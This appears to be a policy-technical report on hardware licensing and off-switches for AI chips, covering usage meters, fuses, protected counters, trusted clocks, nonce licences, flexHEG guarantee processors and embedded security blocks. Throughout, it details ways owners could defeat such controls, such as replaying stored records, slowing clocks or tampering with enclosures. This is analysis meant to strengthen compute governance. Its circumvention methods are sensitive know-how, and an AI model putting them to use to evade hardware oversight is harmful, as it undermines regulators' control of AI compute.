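A licence for a fixed amount of work depends on two records inside the chip: how much work the chip has done and which licences it has already used. An owner who makes the meter run slow gets more work from each licence, and one who erases the list of used licences can reuse a single licence indefinitely. Neither change requires forging the regulator's signature, and nobody outside can correct the records while the chip is offline.

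### What a licence can count

A regulator could limit a chip by calendar time, clock cycles, arithmetic operations or energy.

| Quantity | What measures it | Who could disturb the measurement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | A battery-backed clock, or signed messages from a time server | Anyone who can reset the clock, remove its battery or hold back messages | How much work the chip did before the deadline |
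| Clock cycles | A counter driven by the chip's own clock | The owner, who can change the clock speed; anyone who controls the firmware that reads the counter | Elapsed time, and how much the chip did in each cycle |
| Operations | Performance counters in the chip | Anyone who controls the firmware | What the operations were for |
| Energy | Sensors on the card, or a meter for the building | Anyone who can reach the sensor or its wiring | The kind of work, and differences in efficiency between chips |

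An expiry date is the simplest limit to explain, and it would stop owners from saving up licences, but an offline chip needs a source for the date that it can trust. The regulator could publish a signed date every morning, but the owner could withhold newer messages from the chip. The latest message received would then prove only that the current date is no earlier than the date in that message. A clock inside the chip avoids this problem, but it has to keep running while the chip is unpowered and in the owner's possession.

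Counting operations comes closest to what existing law regulates. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips pass that threshold in about 11.6 days. Each chip has done only 10^21 operations by then, and nobody can tell from one chip's count whether the other 9,999 were training the same model. The H100 has counters for operations, but Ansari points out that they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. He considers them the weakest of three metering designs against a determined opponent.

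Someone other than the owner can measure energy use. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts, which a meter outside the building could detect without relying on the chips. But the meter could not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm.

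Petrie's licence counts clock cycles. How long it lasts depends on the clock frequency:

time = cycles / frequency.

The example licence of 10^15 cycles lasts 5.8 days on a chip running at 2 GHz, or 2 billion cycles a second, and 11.6 days at 1 GHz. Because the licence limits use and not time, a regulator could not rely on it to stop every chip within a week in an emergency.

Halving the clock speed usually gains the owner no extra work from a licence, because the chip also does less each second. But many programs spend part of their time waiting for memory or other chips, so they slow down by less than half. If a program kept 70 per cent of its speed, the owner would get 40 per cent more work from the same licence. Counting idle cycles would use up honest owners' licences while their chips wait, but ignoring those cycles would give dishonest owners a reason to disguise work as idling.

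### How many licences a chip can record

Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, as the chip does for its minimum firmware version. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the record can only grow. Counting this way takes many fuses, however. When an ordinary binary counter goes from 1 to 2, one of its bits returns to zero, which a blown fuse cannot do. Designers therefore commonly use one fuse per step. Trusted Firmware, which publishes reference firmware for Arm processors, gives the example of a ten-bit counter, which needs 1,024 fuse bits.

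At 2 GHz, five years of continuous use takes about 316 of Petrie's example licences, and each would use up one fuse bit. Petrie expects a chip to have tens or perhaps hundreds of bits to spare. If it had 64, each licence would have to last

1,826 days / 64 ≈ 28 days,

or about 5 × 10^15 cycles. A chip with a newly installed licence could therefore run for another 28 days after the regulator withdrew permission, or 57 days at half the clock speed.

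Restarts use up the fuses faster. The chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so each restart requires another licence and another fuse. A chip that restarted every two weeks would use all 64 fuses in 896 days, or about two and a half years. It could then never accept another licence, even if its owner had obeyed every rule. Longer licences would not help, because each restart uses a fuse however much allowance is left.

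New chips could have more fuses. Petrie's 2025 hardware design would need about 2,000 in each licence-checking circuit to support daily licences for five years. Blowing a fuse takes a high voltage from outside the circuit, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable that supply. To guard against this, the chip could read each fuse back and refuse the allowance if the fuse had not changed.

### Restoring an old record

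A chip that keeps its records in ordinary rewritable memory can record any number of licences, but its owner can restore an old copy of the records, which is called a replay or rollback attack. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the attack with a bank account. A protected program stores an encrypted record showing a balance of 300. The account holder keeps a copy, sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restarts the program with the old copy. The balance is 300 again, so the account holder can spend the same money twice.

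An owner could do the same with a licence by restoring a record from before the chip used it. Signing the record does not prevent this. Suppose the chip protects each record R with an authentication code made from a secret key k:

tag = MAC(k, R).

A correct tag shows that the chip wrote R at some point, but not that R is the latest version, because an old copy also has a correct tag.

*Chimera* (2026), a paper on protected computing in distributed systems, explains that trusted execution environments still do not guarantee that a program resumes in the state it was in before an interruption. Designers of secure hardware have known about this weakness for years, but it remains common.

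### The iPhone 5c's passcode counter

In February 2016 the FBI announced that it could not unlock an iPhone 5c recovered from a terrorist suspect. The phone imposed growing delays after repeated wrong passcodes, and owners could set it to erase its data after ten wrong guesses. It stored the count of wrong guesses in a flash memory chip separate from the main processor. Several experts suggested copying that chip's contents and restoring them after every few guesses to reset the count. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters that the method "doesn't work".

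Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, showed that it did. Using parts that cost less than $100, he restored the memory after every six guesses, and the phone then allowed six more. Each round took about 90 seconds. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so trying all of them would take

10,000 / 6 × 90 s = 150,000 s,

or about 42 hours. With copies prepared in advance, each round took 45 seconds and the longest search about 20 hours.

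Skorobogatov's attack worked because the phone's security depended on only the phone writing to its flash memory. He did not break the encryption. Unlocking the data required a secret inside the main processor, so he had to make every guess on the phone itself. Apple had used an undocumented connection and hidden areas of the memory, which slowed him but did not stop him.

In some ways a licence record would be an easier target than a phone's passcode. Flash memory wears out after a few thousand rewrites, and Skorobogatov calculated that guessing a six-digit passcode would take more than 160,000 rewrites, which would probably destroy the chip. An owner replaying a 5.8-day licence would need only about 316 rewrites in five years. If each took 90 seconds, two workstations running day and night could do this for 10,000 chips. Skorobogatov also proposed a device that imitates the memory chip,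 which would remove the need for handling. However, a GPU's memory might be harder to reach than a phone's, particularly if it is inside the chip's package.

Apple later moved the count into protected hardware. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the A11 processor added replay protection to the enclave's working memory. The enclave stores a one-off number beside each block of memory and keeps a summary of these numbers in its own circuits, so an old block put back into memory no longer matches.

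That protects a device while it is running. Starting with the A12, Apple paired the enclave with a separate storage chip for records that must survive a shutdown. In devices first released in autumn 2020 or later, this chip has "counter lockboxes", each holding a counter, a maximum number of attempts and a secret needed to unlock the user's data. The chip raises the counter before it checks a passcode, so an attacker who cuts the power during the check still loses an attempt. If the counter passes the maximum, the chip erases the lockbox.

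The lockbox works because it withholds something the attacker needs. A counter withholds nothing the GPU needs to run, so an owner who controls the firmware can make it ignore the counter. A designer could have the storage chip release a key that the GPU needs to start, but an owner who captured the key once would no longer need the storage chip.

### Counters that cannot go back

A protected counter defeats replay if the chip includes its current value c in the authentication code:

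tag = MAC(k, R, c).

The chip raises the counter c each time it changes the record. It rejects an old copy of the record because the copy contains an old value of c.

Counters like this are part of the standard for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs and servers. *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), published by TCG, the industry body that maintains the standard, requires that a counter never go backward. An attacker cannot reset a counter by deleting it and creating another with the same name, because the new one starts above the old value.

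The TPM standard also lets a TPM keep a counter in working memory and save it only at intervals, which reduces wear on its permanent memory. After an unexpected loss of power, the TPM sets the counter to the highest value it could have reached since the last save. In the standard's example, a saved value of 95,137 becomes 98,303. A licence meter could do the same. If it saved its reading once an hour, the owner would lose up to an hour of allowance in a sudden power cut and could never gain any by cutting the power deliberately.

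Power can also fail between updating the record and raising the counter, which would make the record look like a replay even on a chip nobody has tampered with. Trusted Firmware's design uses three counters, which the firmware raises at different points in the update, so that a device can recover from a power failure and still reject older records.

Commercial trusted execution environments rarely offer counters of this kind, according to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026).

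### Intel's trusted clock

Intel once provided almost exactly what an offline licence needs. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let part of a program run in a protected area of the processor, called an enclave. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (2017), by Intel employees Cen and Zhang, described counters and a trusted clock for enclaves on computers with no network connection. One of its examples was a media licence with an expiry date and a limited number of plays.

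SGX had no clock or permanent counter of its own, so Intel used the ones in its management engine, a small, separate processor in the computer's chipset. The engine has a battery-backed clock and storage that resists replay. The clock counted seconds from a reference point and did not give the date. If someone replaced the battery, the engine generated a new random "epoch" value. An enclave could then tell that the clock had restarted, but not how much time had passed.

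Matetic and colleagues found that each counter increase took between 80 and 250 milliseconds and that the memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. A program that raised a counter every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in three days, and one that did so every minute would take two years. A usage meter meant to last five years could therefore save its reading at most once every two and a half minutes.

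Matetic's team also found that removing the battery or reinstalling Intel's software deleted all the counters. If a licensed chip treats a missing counter as a fresh start, its owner can erase its history by removing a battery. If it treats the loss as tampering, a flat battery stops an honest owner's chip until the regulator intervenes.

Intel has largely abandoned the service. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) dates the end of the trusted time function to 2020. Intel removed the service from Linux and states that enclaves on server hardware, the kind that houses AI chips, do not have it. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* (2021), some cloud companies use a remote time source instead, and some use a TPM for counters.

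### Clocks in TPMs and protected virtual machines

A TPM's clock is less useful than its counters. According to the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_readclock*, the clock counts the milliseconds the TPM has been powered on since it was last cleared, so it stops when the server is off. Reference code from TCG (2014) prevents anyone from setting the clock back, and Android's copy of that code marks the reading as unsafe after a disorderly shutdown.

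These rules do not guarantee that the clock runs at the right speed. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. With a clock running 32.5 per cent slow, a 30-day licence would last about 44 days (30 / 0.675).

Recent server processors make the clock inside a protected virtual machine harder to tamper with. Intel's TDX detects when the host's software has shifted a virtual machine's clock and raises an error. AMD's SecureTSC keeps each virtual machine's clock rising steadily even if the host tries to change it. Both features protect a cloud customer from the operator's software, but not from an owner with laboratory equipment. These clocks also restart with the processor, so they can measure an interval but cannot establish the date after a shutdown.

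Machines can also check one another's clocks. In a system called Triad, a group of enclaves get the time from one another, or from a remote server when they cannot. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne rebuilt Triad from its published description and found that an attacker could make one machine's clock run fast by delaying its messages to the time server. Honest machines then jumped ahead to match it. TriHaRd, the improved version, uses other machines only to check a clock, not to set it. It aims to keep drift within 15 microseconds a second, about 1.3 seconds a day, if attackers control fewer than half the machines.

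ROTE takes a similar approach to counters. When an enclave updates its record, it sends the new count to enclaves on other machines, and after a restart it retrieves the latest value from them. On a fast local network, an update adds only one or two milliseconds.

Both systems are a poor fit for a data centre where one owner controls every machine in the group. Matetic and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who resets the whole group can return it to its initial state. A regulator could add its own machine to the group, but the chips would then need a connection to it.

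### Checking one meter against another

Petrie also suggests measuring a chip's use in several ways and comparing the results. If a chip recorded one week's worth of cycles but two weeks' worth of energy, someone had probably tampered with a meter. Petrie proposes that the chip discard the rest of its allowance if the check fails.

The check also needs some tolerance, because honest chips vary their clock speed and power use. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, an owner could slow one meter by almost that much and get up to 11 per cent more work from each licence. That loss would be acceptable for most rules. A narrower tolerance would catch more cheating but would also take allowances from more owners who had not cheated.

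Meters can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the Triad experiments, an enclave counted how many simple instructions it completed while the processor's clock advanced by 15 million ticks, or about five milliseconds. Excluding two outliers, the count averaged 632,182 with a standard deviation of only 2.9, so even a tiny change in the clock's rate would have shown up. But the attack on Triad changed how much real time the enclave assigned to each tick, not the clock's rate. Similarly, if an owner slowed the signal that drives all of a chip's clocks, the ratios between them would stay the same, and a time limit based on those clocks would last longer.

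Apple's Secure Enclave has circuits that monitor voltage and frequency and stop the enclave if either leaves its safe range. Such circuits would catch extreme changes, but not a clock slowed within that range.

Redundant meters also don't protect against replay if the chip saves all their readings in the same rewritable memory. Restoring an old copy of that memory restores every reading at once, so the readings still agree.

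### Fresh nonces instead of stored records

For a chip without protected memory, Petrie proposes a method that needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce, which the owner sends to the regulator to sign. The chip accepts only a licence that matches its current nonce, so old licences do not work. The allowance is held in working memory and starts at zero when the power comes on, so the owner has no saved allowance to restore.

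With a 128-bit nonce, accidental repeats are not a practical concern. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce would match an earlier one is about 10^-25.

The method depends on the random number generator instead. If an attacker made a GPU's generator return the same value every time, as Google did to AMD's processors with EntrySign, the chip would produce the same nonce at every start, so one saved licence would always work. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness. The nonce and the allowance must also be stored where the owner cannot rewrite them while the chip is running, which rules out GPU memory exposed to attacks like GPUBreach.

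The main burden on honest owners is needing an answer from the regulator after every power cut. The messages are small (160 kilobytes of nonces for 10,000 chips), so a connected data centre might wait only seconds. A disconnected site would have to send the nonces out and bring the licences back. If a courier took two days for the round trip and a chip's time were worth $2 an hour, a single blackout would cost a 10,000-chip site $960,000 in lost computing. A failure at the regulator's end would keep even connected sites from restarting.

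### What a chip has to give up

A chip without protected memory or a trusted clock cannot simultaneously work offline, keep its allowance through a power cut, and resist replay. To restore its allowance after restarting offline, it must read a saved record, which the owner can replace with an earlier copy.

| How the chip keeps track | Can restart without the regulator | Keeps unused allowance through a power cut | Resists replay | What it depends on |
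|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in ordinary flash memory | Yes | Yes | No | The owner leaving the memory alone |
| Used licences marked in fuses | Yes, with a spare licence | No | Yes | Enough unused fuses |
| Record tied to a protected counter | Yes | Yes, except for use since the last save | Yes | Memory that the owner cannot reset or wear out |
| Expiry date and battery-backed clock | Yes | Yes, until the date passes | Yes, unless the owner resets or slows the clock | The battery and the clock's accuracy |
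| Fresh nonce at each start | No | No | Yes | Random numbers and a regulator who answers |

Hardware that protects the counter or clock from the chip's owner can avoid the trade-off, but it creates new risks for honest owners. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on tamper-proof AI chips, proposes a real-time clock covered by tamper detection and powered during shipping by batteries or a power supply. One of its suggested fail-safes would destroy the chip if the power ran out. Owners would gain nothing by removing the battery, but a battery failure in a warehouse could destroy an honest owner's $30,000 chip.

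For chips already in use, a regulator could choose a method based on whether the site is connected. Connected data centres can use nonces with little delay and without protected memory on the GPU. Disconnected sites would need fuses or a protected counter, but Nvidia has not published how many spare fuses an H100 has or whether a firmware update could use them. Until it does, a regulator cannot work out how long an offline licence for an H100 would have to last.

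## Designs that rely less on the chip's firmware: guarantee processors and embedded off-switches

A licensing scheme for existing chips has to use the hardware Nvidia already included, such as the H100's spare fuses. Two proposals would instead add purpose-built hardware, so that a flaw in the chip's ordinary firmware no longer defeats the rule. One puts a second processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof box. The other spreads thousands of small licence checkers across the chip. James Petrie, who wrote the firmware-only licensing design, worked on both.

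### A second processor beside the AI chip

The sealed box is part of a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, had the original idea, and *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a full design. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then commissioned a longer study. Its first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), presents the hardware as a substitute for the trusted third party that rival states lack.

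The guarantee processor is an added component that sits between the AI chip and everything else. Data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through it, so it can monitor the chip's work, sign claims about it, and block it. Its makers would publish both its circuit design and its firmware, which is easier than publishing a GPU's because the guarantee processor is much smaller and contains few trade secrets. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source root-of-trust designs, could be starting points.

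Placing the guarantee processor on the data path, which the designers call an interlock, takes much of the GPU's firmware out of the trusted computing base. Altered GPU firmware could report a false usage count, but it could not exchange data with another chip unless the guarantee processor let the data through.

The GPU still does the arithmetic, so the guarantee processor also needs a way to confirm that the declared work is the real work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the study's second part, suggests repeating a random sample. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of its power could repeat the work of one of them. If the owner falsified 1,000 operations and the processor rechecked one in 192 at random, the chance of missing them all would be

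(191/192)^1,000 ≈ 0.5 per cent.

This assumes that the owner cannot predict which operations the processor will check, or feed it false copies of the data.

Guarantee processors could also count work across a cluster, which a meter on a single chip cannot do. Each would keep a list of the chips whose work could have influenced its data, with an operation count for each, and send the list with any data it passed on. Separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, little compared with the gigabytes that chips in a cluster exchange. An owner might disguise the results of earlier training as outside data,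 so an auditor would have to vouch for outside data, or the system would have to delay it, possibly for months.

All of this needs encryption between chips, so that an owner cannot forge the lists. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all traffic between H100s would take about 3 per cent of each chip's computing power, and encrypting the traffic to its memory about 11 per cent. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead. Ansari still considers the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor an open engineering question.

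Software-only verification would not need the extra processor. Zero-knowledge proofs, for instance, let someone prove a claim about a computation without revealing its contents, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* judges that they currently require far too much computation for AI workloads.

| Part of the design | What it defends against | What it still relies on |
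|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Flaws and backdoors in the GPU's firmware | Its own boot code, keys and circuits |
| Interlock | False reports about data entering or leaving the GPU | There being no other route for data |
| Enclosure | Probing, circuit editing and memory interposers | Sensors that notice every kind of intrusion |
| Self-disablement | An owner who opens the box without caring who knows | Acting before the attacker can stop it |
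| Group approval of updates | One party signing firmware that removes or abuses the rules | Too few dishonest or careless signatories to approve an update |
| Encrypted links | Reading or forging traffic between chips | Every other chip keeping its keys secret |

### The box

The enclosure is needed because the owner has the hardware and could tamper with it. Its walls would contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it, and other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power is off.

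The right response to an alarm depends on the rule. If inspectors only need to verify past use, a box that shows visible damage is enough. If the chip has to obey a rule that its owner may one day openly reject, the box has to disable the chip before the owner can reach the guarantee processor. To do this, the designers consider a burst of voltage from stored charge, thousands of one-time fuses spread through the chip, and a thin layer of material that burns when ignited. They would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, because a flaw in the guarantee firmware might otherwise let an attacker destroy a whole data centre.

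Evidence about how well such boxes work is mixed. According to an expert cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, security researchers have broken every hardware security module they have been able to obtain. *Technical Options*, however, counts four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest FIPS 140 rating, Level 4, and notes that nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. The H100 is validated only at Level 2.

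In August 2024, the flexHEG designers thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, in *Technical Options*, they considered it likely but could not estimate the cost per device. The enclosure's value depends on this cost, which is c in the formula for attacks on chips. If c is $50,000, opening the enclosure costs more than a $30,000 chip, but if c is $500, the enclosure adds little protection.

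Level 4 devices are also small and produce little heat compared with an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues calculated that if an H100 had to shed its 700 watts through 2 centimetres of solid copper, the chip would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the box. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Letting in air or coolant would help, but it would require holes in the box.

Repairs are another difficulty. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. With one GPU per box, operators could discard a faulty unit. A box around a whole rack would be easier to build, but technicians could not open it to replace a part, and an attacker who defeated it would gain access to every GPU inside.

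The enclosure must also protect the connections between components. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might leave the AI chip itself intact and exploit these connections by taking the package apart and reassembling it. A smuggler could avoid the enclosure entirely by diverting GPUs before anyone attaches a guarantee processor. Building the processor into the GPU's silicon would prevent this, but outsiders would find it harder to audit, and only the chip maker could build it in. Alternatively, the GPU could require a cryptographic handshake with a particular guarantee processor before it would run. The GPU's firmware or circuits would have to perform that check, so the design would again depend on Nvidia's code.

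### Who can change the rules

A published design still needs updates, and the guarantee processor would install one only if enough members of a named group had signed it. Changing the whole system could require a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures. An update could also change the group's membership or the number of signatures required, which would let an agreement between two countries grow to include others. The same power would also let any coalition that reached the threshold even once remove the other members.

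To make owners keep up with these updates, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the GPU if its owner has not installed one for, say, three months. In *flexHEG*, an undated talk, Davidad proposed that rules might change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency. A broadcast could deliver them through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that a secure data centre would not have to send anything out. A three-month interval gives an owner up to three months to exploit a published flaw in the guarantee firmware, but if chips needed an update every ten minutes, a jammed broadcast could stop them all.

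Forced updates would give the signatories great power over owners, who might face stricter rules each year. To limit that power, the designers suggest a basic set of rules to which any owner could always return, such as a cap on cluster size. *Technical Options* acknowledges that if this permanent version contains a vulnerability, nobody can patch it without the owner's cooperation. A guaranteed right to return to old firmware is an exception to rollback protection, and a cheating owner would look for flaws in that firmware first.

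### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's embedded off-switch consists of thousands of "security blocks", small circuits spread through the chip, and has no box or second processor. Each block does a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while it has an allowance. As in the fresh-nonce method, the allowance starts at zero and rises only when the block receives a licence signed for its own latest nonce. Each operation uses up some of the allowance.

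The chip's existing controllers would collect the nonces and distribute the licences, but the blocks' security would not depend on them. An attacker who took over the GPU's firmware could discard a licence or send it to the wrong block, but that would only stop the chip. Making a licence requires the regulator's secret key, which is not on the chip. Each block holds only the matching public key, fixed in its circuitry at manufacture.

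The blocks can be small because checking a signature takes few circuits. A compact design for ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme, needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 to estimate the size of a block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore take

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

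Redundancy reverses the usual advantage of the attacker, who normally needs to find only one weak point. Here the attacker has to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose an attacker with an ion-beam tool could disable one block cleanly 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance of doing so 10,000 times in a row would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.0045 per cent,

or about one chip in 22,000. A chip that could work with some broken parts would give better odds. Time would still be a problem, because at one minute per block, each chip would need almost seven days on the instrument, and 10,000 chips would need about 190 years.

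These calculations assume that defeating one block does not help an attacker defeat the next, but this is false for several of the possible attacks Petrie lists.

| Attack | Do thousands of blocks help? | Petrie's other defences |
|---|---|---|
| Editing circuits | Yes, each block needs its own edit | Place the check beside the logic it controls |
| Voltage or laser disturbance | Yes, if the blocks make their checks at different times | Circuits that detect a disturbance and cancel the allowance |
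| Routing work around the blocks | Only if blocks guard every path | Audit the chip's layout |
| Reusing an old licence | Not if all the blocks produce their nonces in the same flawed way | Mix several sources of randomness |
| Backdoor added in design or manufacture | No, it can be in every copy | Dismantle and image a sample of chips |
| Break in the signature scheme | No | Use several schemes on one chip |
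| Theft of the regulator's key | No | Require several signers; use different keys for different batches |
| Destruction of the regulator's key | No, every chip would stop | Keep backups in several places |

A break in the signature scheme has become a more pressing worry since Petrie published the design in September 2025. Findings from December 2026 have cast doubt on 256-bit elliptic curves, and a public key fixed in silicon cannot be changed. A stolen signing key would also be worse than in the firmware version, because a whole batch of chips would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips worked.

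Petrie proposes mixing different kinds of blocks. Some could use post-quantum signatures and others a secret key shared with the regulator. One kind would use no cryptography and would instead hold 10,000 secret bits that the regulator also knows. Each monthly licence would have to supply 50 of these bits, chosen at random. About 100 licences over five years would reveal up to 5,000 bits. Petrie estimates that an attacker who had recorded them all would need 2^25 guesses to forge a licence, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

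That estimate is too high, because it treats every request as average, while an attacker could benefit from requests that happen to ask mostly for bits already revealed. For each bit, the attacker has a half chance of knowing it and otherwise a half chance of guessing it, so the chance of getting all 50 right is

(3/4)^50 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million.

At one attempt a second, that takes about 20 days. Using 20,000 secret bits is an easy fix, since only a quarter would be known after five years and a forgery would take about 500 years.

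Mixing designs has drawbacks for honest owners. The chip works only if all of its blocks work, so a fault in any one design could stop the whole chip, and each design needs its own testing.

Petrie's calculation of the risk of repeated nonces assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day for every block. At that scale, the regulator would also have to make two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks. Petrie estimates that the nonces would amount to roughly 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which a disconnected data centre might not want to send because secrets could be hidden in it.

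Ansari writes that the 40,000-transistor budget "appears tight" once designers add circuits to detect voltage disturbances and to stop secrets from leaking through power use or timing. Such protection takes up space, power and design effort, as it does in smartcards and payment terminals.

The objection is only partly convincing. Even if protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would occupy 1.5 per cent of an H100. Petrie's main block has no secret to leak, because it only checks signatures with a public key. Protection against leaks would matter for the blocks that share a secret with the regulator, but detecting voltage disturbances matters for all of them, because attacks of that kind work even on a block that holds no secret.

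Ansari also criticises the embedded blocks for being exposed, since they lie across the chip's surface with no tamper-proof boundary around them. The flexHEG design puts its protection in one enclosure, which creates a single point of failure. Ansari prefers the enclosed processor for international verification. The two approaches can be combined, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences for embedded blocks. An attacker would then have to open the enclosure without setting off its alarm and still make thousands of separate edits.

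### What a proof would cover

Both designs replace a large body of firmware with something small enough to verify formally. Formal verification means writing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. For a licence checker, the specification might be that the chip computes only when its allowance is above zero, and that the allowance rises only after a valid signature on the current nonce.

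Rohlf worried about memory errors in protected code written in C. These errors are a common source of attacks, and a proof can rule them out. Davidad points to HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. In this view, the remaining work is development rather than basic research, and AI should make it much cheaper. That work includes adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and verifying them.

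The main attraction for rival governments is that they can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it. Each government could run the proof checker on its own computers, compile the published firmware itself, and compare the resulting hash with the one in a chip's attestation report. An inspector cannot do this with the H100's closed firmware.

The proof is conditional, however. Let F be the firmware and S its specification. What the computer checks has the form

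if B, H and K hold, then F meets S,

where B is the claim that earlier start-up stages load F unaltered, H is the claim that the silicon behaves as its designers intended, and K is the claim that nobody misuses the signing and update keys. If B, H or K is false, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the chip. And if S is the wrong specification, the firmware can meet it perfectly and still be insecure.

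| Assumption | How it has failed | What anyone can show |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | AMD chose an unsuitable hash for its microcode check | Experts can review it, but no proof can establish it |
| Start-up loads the verified code | One Supermicro board checked the bootloader but not the kernel | A proof of the boot code, if outsiders can see that code |
| The silicon behaves as designed | Rowhammer flipped bits in GPU memory | Tests of designs and inspection of sample chips |
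| Nobody misuses the update keys | Nvidia signed driver 470.05 by mistake | Nothing mathematical; it depends on people and procedures |

AMD's EntrySign flaw shows why the choice of specification matters. AMD could have proved that its processors met a specification to check microcode with AES-CMAC, and forged microcode would still have loaded. A specification requiring that no one without AMD's signing key could produce acceptable microcode would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, a specification that a controller installs only the code whose signature it checked would have exposed the Supermicro flaws.

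Some code in the lower layers may already be verified. According to *Technical Options*, the security logic on the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs "appears to be formally verified", a judgement based on a paper from AdaCore, which sells verification tools. If so, Nvidia's code may be better than a cautious regulator would assume. But that phrase does not specify which properties Nvidia proved or whether they cover the boot ROM, and outsiders without the code cannot rerun the proof. Anyone can read the designs of OpenTitan and Caliptra and check a proof about them, but publishing a design does not prove that it is correct.

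Formal proofs offer the least protection against physical attacks, which an attacker with a laboratory is best equipped to carry out. Davidad thinks it is less clear that engineers can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks. *Technical Options* also raises the possibility that a state helping to design the hardware would plant a subtle weakness in a part that is hard to verify formally, for example by designing an enclosure that one kind of laser can penetrate.

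A proof about a design also cannot show that the factory built that design. To check, inspectors would have to dismantle and image randomly chosen chips. If 10,000 of 2 million chips had been altered, a sample of about 600 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Destroying 600 chips at $30,000 each would cost $18 million, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

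### Prototypes, money and dates

Neither design is close to production. In April 2026 Ansari rated both, like on-chip metering, as still requiring research and development. The flexHEG team began a proof of concept in 2024, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit, but never intended it to meet all of the security requirements. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype that measures power use in detail from outside the chip, which could help to monitor a GPU but is far from an interlock that controls one.

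Much of the known funding comes from philanthropy and ARIA. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round, run on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson, for research to show that flexHEGs are feasible. *Technical Options* estimates that building a working version independently would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Its estimates for the enclosure, the processor, the workload records and the automated checks total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them.

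Time is the tighter limit. The designers wanted flexHEGs ready for large data centres by 2027. *Technical Options* estimates that chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a chip maker started in December 2026, its new chips would displace the older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act could let the Commerce Department wait until December 2030 to require stronger mechanisms, and if the chip maker waited until then to start, both dates would be four years later.

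Ansari also argues that governments can require such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that China is investing heavily to end that concentration.

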